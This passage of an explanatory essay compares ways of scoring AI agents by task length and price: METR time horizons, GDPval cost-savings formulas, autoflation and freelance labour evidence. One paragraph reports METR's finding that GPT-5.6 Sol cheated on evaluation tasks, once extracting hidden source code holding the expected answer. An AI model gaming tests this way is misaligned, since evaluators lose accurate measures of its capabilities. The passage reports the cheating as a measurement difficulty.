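| | One-hour tasks solved | Six-hour tasks solved | Score by count | Score by hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54 of 60 | 1 of 10 | 79% | 50% | 2.45 hours |
| Model B | 30 of 60 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | None |

Model A's success rate falls from 90% on one-hour tasks to 10% on six-hour tasks, so its curve crosses 50% at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(1 × 6) ≈ 2.45 hours. Model B succeeds half the time at both lengths, so its curve is flat and no particular length marks the limit of what it can do. The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem with the Remote Labor Index, where success did not fall as projects got longer.

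If the evaluator adds another 60 one-hour tasks and the success rates stay the same, Model A's score by hours rises from 50% to 63%, because a weighted average depends on the mix of tasks. Its time horizon doesn't change, because a horizon describes how success changes with task length, provided that the curve fits the data.

Errors in the human times also affect the two measures differently. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, the horizon doubles, but the hours-weighted score is still correct because the error cancels out.

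Small tasks add up in a weighted score, but they don't combine into a longer time horizon. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a client could split the work among 1,000 people. If the client pays $50 per problem, the problems together add $50,000 to a dollar total.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the measure as based on the longest task a model can complete, but the regression it then describes works differently. A model can fail tasks well below its horizon and solve others well above it. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

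### Replacing hours with prices in the curve

An evaluator could fit the same curve to prices and report the price at which a model succeeds half the time. If every task has the same hourly wage *r*, this adds nothing, because

log(price) = log *r* + log(hours)

Pricing every task at the same hourly rate *r* shifts the whole curve sideways by log *r*. At $50 an hour, every model's horizon is multiplied by 50, so Model A's horizon of 2.45 hours becomes $122. Tasks and models keep the same order by price as by time.

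When wages differ between tasks, their order can change. The ten-hour transcription takes five times as long as the contract review but costs the same. If a model solves most legal tasks and few transcriptions, a curve based on price will show its performance differently from a curve based on time. The difference would come partly from the choice of wages, which the evaluator would have to defend.

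### The limits of METR's current horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes and that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which fits only the possible faster trend since 2024.

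As the horizons grew, METR began to run out of long tasks. To estimate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models were failing fewer tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of these. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

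Cheating is another difficulty. In June, METR (2026) found that the time horizon it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The horizon is longer if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. An evaluator who scores by dollars must likewise decide whether to credit a model with the full price of a task it cheated on.

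*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The new set covers a wider range of task lengths, but the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so doubts remain about how long the tasks take.

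Those doubts affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

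The horizons also come mostly from self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are probably longer than an expert who knew it would need. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

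OpenAI's October success rates on its own research tasks suggest how large the difference can be. They were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type drawn through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, if the groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges). OpenAI's March estimates of 23% and 13% would give about 50 minutes. Both horizons are rough, and the March figure depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

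A 2.2-hour horizon is far below the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can do. He attributes this partly to offline tests with mechanical grading, which favor clear-cut tasks over messier real ones. This is a good reason not to apply METR's horizon to everyday work, but OpenAI's tasks and its way of judging success also differ from METR's, so the two horizons don't measure the same thing.

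### Choosing the measure

The right measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| What share of the tasks in this set can the model complete? | Pass rate or automation rate |
| What share of the human working time in this set do those tasks represent? | Hours-weighted score |
| What share of the set's total price do they represent? | Dollar-weighted score |
| How long can tasks of this kind get before the model fails half of them? | 50% time horizon |

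A freelance platform needs the dollar-weighted score to see how much of its billing involves work AI can do. A manager planning staff time should use the hour-weighted score, since ten hours of transcription take up ten hours of someone's time whatever the pay. The time horizon is more useful to a developer deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour or two-day job, if the job resembles the tasks used to estimate the horizon.

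Evaluators should choose their main measure before they see any results. After the Remote Labor Index launched, xAI could have cited one correct figure from the paper to claim that Grok 4 beat GPT-5, and OpenAI could have cited another to claim the opposite.

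## Turning a score into a claim about earnings or savings

Neither xAI nor OpenAI could have shown income to support a claim about earnings. The $858 that Grok 4 "earned" on the Remote Labor Index is the total price freelancers had reported for the projects it completed.

### Earnings that nobody received

The claim that a model earned $1,000 is hypothetical. For the model to earn that money, a client would have had to choose it over the freelancers who applied, agree to pay it the same price and accept its work. A freelancer had already finished the job. Benchmarks also credit the same payout to every model that completes the project, although a client would pay only once.

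Mazeika and colleagues call the $143,991 for completing every project "profit", but it is revenue, because the agent's running costs have not been subtracted.

The price also depends on only people being able to do the work. The café owner paid $150 to have his booking form repaired when his main alternative was another freelancer. If a model could fix it, he would pay the model's developer perhaps a dollar for tokens, and nobody would receive $150. A safer claim is that the model produced acceptable versions of work once priced at a certain amount.

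A claim about savings is easier to defend than one about earnings, because it compares two ways of getting the same work done. But it has to include the cost of checking the model's work and redoing the tasks it failed.

### Trying the model once

Patwardhan and colleagues include both costs in an appendix on GDPval's 220 public tasks. They imagine an expert who has a model attempt the task, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expert always pays for the model (*M*) and the review (*R*), and bears the full human cost (*H*) only when the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability *w*, then:

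expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H*

The average human cost is $361. The average review cost is $86, for 109 minutes of an expert's time. GPT-5 had a success rate of 39.0% in 2025. Dividing the human cost by GPT-5's running cost gives a ratio of 474, so each attempt cost about $0.76. With review and rework included:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $306.97

$361 / $306.97 = 1.18

The 474-fold advantage shrinks to 1.18-fold, a saving of $54 per task. The advantage in speed falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. The appendix gives these cost ratios for four OpenAI models:

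| Model | Success rate | Human cost / model cost | With one attempt, review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

The simple ratio ranks the models in reverse order of success, because the weakest one was the cheapest to run. Using GPT-4o would have cost more than leaving the work to the expert. Trying a model saves money only if *w* · *H* exceeds *M* + *R*, which at these prices requires a success rate above about 24%.

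These ratios use averages across all tasks, which can hide a loss. Suppose half the tasks cost $100 and the other half $622, which still averages $361. If the model succeeds on 60% of the cheap tasks and 18% of the expensive ones, its average success rate is still 39%, but rework costs an average of $275 instead of $220. That brings the total to $362, which eliminates the saving. GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer, so the real saving may have been below 15%. An expert could recover some of it by using the model only on tasks where it is likely to succeed.

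The standard for success matters even more. The formula counts a complete redo for every deliverable that falls short of the expert's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They rated most of the rest as acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% of the ratings they preferred GPT-5's. If an employer redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, about 18% of all tasks would need rework. The expected cost would then be $151, and the same model would have a 2.4-fold advantage.

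Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of reviewing the human's work, although many employers would review it. Adding $86 to the cost of every human deliverable would raise GPT-5's advantage from 1.18-fold to 1.24-fold.

### Newer success rates

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons in April 2026. That rate isn't fully comparable with the 2025 figure, because the cost appendix counts a deliverable as a success only if graders rated it better than the human's, which excludes ties. Ties should count in a cost calculation, since a deliverable as good as the expert's doesn't need redoing.

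Brand and Burnham give wins and ties separately for GPT-5.2 Pro, which makes it possible to see how much the definition matters. The table keeps the 2025 costs of $0.76 per attempt and $86 per review:

| Model | Success rate | Expected cost | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39.0% | $307 | 1.18-fold |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026, wins only | 60% | $231 | 1.56-fold |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026, wins and ties | 74% | $181 | 2.00-fold |
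| GPT-5.5, April 2026, wins and ties | 84.9% | $141 | 2.56-fold |

The newer models may cost more to run, but this makes little difference. At $10 per attempt, GPT-5.5 would still have a 2.40-fold advantage. Review makes up $86 of its $141 cost, so cheaper checking would now save more than a better model could. Even a model that never failed would have only a 4.2-fold advantage if an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable.

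These results are probably out of date too, but OpenAI's later announcements don't give a rate that fits the formula. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an Elo score for GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, and the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval.

### Higher wages and repeated attempts

GDPval's median wages may be too low for its experts. Doubling them would double the simple ratio from 474 to 948. But the reviewer is also an expert, so the review cost would double as well:

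$722 / ($0.76 + $172 + 0.61 × $722) = 1.18

Only the $0.76 stays the same, and it is too small to affect the result. The wage does affect a claim in dollars, since the saving per task rises from $54 to $109.

An expert who rejects the first deliverable can also ask for another. With up to *n* attempts, each followed by a review, the expected cost is:

(*M* + *R*) · (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ) / *w* + (1 − *w*)ⁿ · *H*

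The first part is the expected cost of the attempts, and the second is the cost of doing the task after *n* failures. With no limit on attempts, the total approaches (*M* + *R*) / *w*, or about $222 for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues report a 1.63-fold advantage for this strategy.

The formula gives every new attempt the same 39% chance, even on a task the model has already failed several times. At the other extreme, the model might always succeed on 39% of the tasks and always fail on the rest:

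| Maximum attempts | Cost if each attempt has a 39% chance | Cost if the model always fails the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $307 | $307 |
| 2 | $274 | $360 |
| 3 | $254 | $413 |

The expert alone costs $361, so in the last column a second attempt uses up almost the whole saving and a third causes a loss. Real tasks are probably somewhere in between. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula underestimates the savings from using the model, because experts can improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Data from experts who asked for second attempts would show which effect is larger.

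### Mistakes that get past the reviewer

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields.

In their severity ratings, about 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, or about 1.8% of all its deliverables. As a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer misses one in ten of these. About one task in 550 would then end in a catastrophe, and an average loss of about $30,000 per catastrophe would cancel the $54 saved per task. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, while a bad set of slides probably wouldn't.

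Professionals make expensive mistakes too, so a fair comparison would set the model's rate of such mistakes against theirs. The severity ratings cover only the model's deliverables, so they don't provide a rate for professionals.

### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole Remote Labor Index falls if someone completes each project by the cheapest method that works:

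autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

If an AI fails a project, its cost for that project counts as infinite, so the project's cost remains the cost of having a human do it. This approach resembles a consumer price index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods over time.

Suppose the café owner needs three things and can use two AI agents:

| Project | Freelancer | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest success |
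|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $200 | $5, acceptable | $2, acceptable | $2 |
| Animated advertisement | $700 | $20, not acceptable | $10, not acceptable | $700 |
| Chart of bookings | $100 | $8, acceptable | $3, not acceptable | $8 |
| Total | $1,000 | $33 | $15 | $710 |

Autoflation is 1 − $710 / $1,000, or 29%. But the owner would get his spending down to $710 only if he knew in advance which agent would succeed at which task. Otherwise he has to run both agents on everything, for $48, and check six deliverables, for $54 if each check costs $9. He still needs the $700 freelancer, so the total is $802 and his costs fall by about 20%. Using only Agent A would bring the total to $760. Adding an agent can never lower autoflation, even though a client has to pay to run it and check its work.

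In the benchmark's October 2025 results, the cost of checking Manus's work would have exceeded the savings. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable, which costs about $9 at the hourly rate implied by GDPval's reviews. Checking each of Manus's 240 deliverables once would have cost about $2,160, while the projects it completed were worth $1,720. The evaluators could also compare each deliverable with a professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have.

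The published earnings imply that autoflation was between 1.1% and 4.6% at that time. The upper limit is reached if no two agents completed the same project, in which case the completed projects were worth $6,626, or 4.6% of the benchmark's total value. The lower limit comes from Manus alone, which would have reduced the cost of the projects by at least 1.1% even if it had spent its full $30 budget on each success.

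By July 2026 the agents succeeded more often, but they could also spend more. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median project costs $200. If the model used its whole budget on a median project, a success would save $50, minus the cost of checking the work.

An AI judge could make checking cheaper by choosing which deliverables a person should look at. The Center for AI Safety's judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and human evaluators accepted 15. Checking only those 43 would cost about $390, instead of $2,160 for checking every deliverable. This works only if most of the 15 are among the 43, which we can't tell from the two acceptance rates alone.

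### What AI supply does to prices

Autoflation compares AI with what freelancers charged in the past. Once clients can use AI, freelancers' prices may change too.

Suppose a model can repair the café's booking form for $1, and the owner spends 15 minutes, or $7.50 worth of his time, testing the result. If the model always succeeds, he has no reason to pay anyone more than $8.50. The freelancer won't work for less than $90, so she loses the job, although the repair is still worth $600 to the owner.

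If the model succeeds only half the time, the owner tries it first and hires her when it fails. She can still charge $150 per job, but she gets half as many jobs, so a study of earnings would find a large drop that a study of prices would miss. Her price might even rise, because she gets only the faults the model couldn't fix.

She can also use the model herself. If it cuts her work from three hours to one, her minimum price falls from $90 to $30 at the same hourly rate. Other freelancers' minimums fall too, and competition between them can push the price down toward the new minimum. But a lower price may attract clients who wouldn't have paid $150, so her total income could rise or fall.

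A benchmark's dollar total becomes less realistic as models improve. If a model could do all of SWE-Lancer's jobs cheaply, clients would no longer pay $1 million for them.

### Freelance earnings since 2023

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a November interview study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes the last of these effects. Most of the freelancers used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that when clients and workers use the same tools, prices come to be based on the faster working time. The interviews are good evidence of how this pressure on prices arises, but 30 accounts can't show how far prices have fallen.

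*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* summarizes results from Yiu and colleagues (2026), who found that the freelancers most exposed to AI shifted away from their old fields and bid on higher-value contracts. Specialized skills made this shift harder.

A good reputation may not protect freelancers from losing work to AI. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings. Experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and some evidence suggested they did worse. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) attributes a similar finding to Hui and colleagues (2024), who studied artists after the arrival of image generators. Both papers may be describing the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

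Hui and colleagues estimated that freelancers in exposed occupations had about 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the new tools appeared in 2022. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3%, which could mean lower prices for the same work or a shift to smaller jobs. The tools have improved a great deal since 2022.

Changes in demand have varied by type of work. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found large declines in demand for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, with the sharpest drop in short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found 17% fewer postings for image creation and more competition among freelancers.

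Most of these studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and workers who change fields can bias that comparison. If translators start bidding on bookkeeping jobs, bookkeepers' earnings may fall too. The gap between the two groups would then understate the total harm to freelancers.

There is fairly strong evidence that exposed freelancers lost work and income. The evidence on the price of a given job is weaker, because the mix of jobs changed at the same time. Researchers could measure that price directly by posting the same set of briefs every year and recording the bids, which would give them a price index to compare with autoflation.

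### Can priced scores forecast labor-market effects?

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that benchmarks can give an early warning of AI's economic effects, because a benchmark can test what models do before people adopt them. Adoption rates and GDP growth show a technology's effects only after people have started using it, and electricity took decades to spread through the economy.

Mazeika and colleagues make a stronger argument by contrasting AI with electronic calculators. The human calculators whom those machines replaced could learn other jobs that the machines couldn't do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, so it could also learn the new jobs that people moved into. If so, a rising score on current projects is also evidence about jobs that don't exist yet. But the argument applies to scores near 100%. A model that completes a fifth of the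 projects may just be good at a few kinds of work.

Brand and Burnham are more cautious. They expect scores on these benchmarks to rise along with AI's practical usefulness, but the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole jobs. They predict that professionals will delegate more work to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do. The GDPval calculation supports their prediction about checking, since review makes up most of the remaining cost at an 84.9% success rate.

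Forecasting demand for freelancers from a benchmark's overall score can also miss categories where demand is already falling. In October 2025 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only 2.5%. But from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing postings on Upwork had fallen more than twice as fast as postings overall, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*.

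Priced scores are therefore more useful for predicting which kinds of work AI will affect than for predicting how much people will earn, but even the first use needs testing. An evaluator could rank categories of work by AI's success rate in one year, then check whether contracts and earnings fell most in the highest-ranked categories over the next two years. The test would have to include the categories that benchmarks leave out, and it would work better with a success rate for each category than with a single dollar total.
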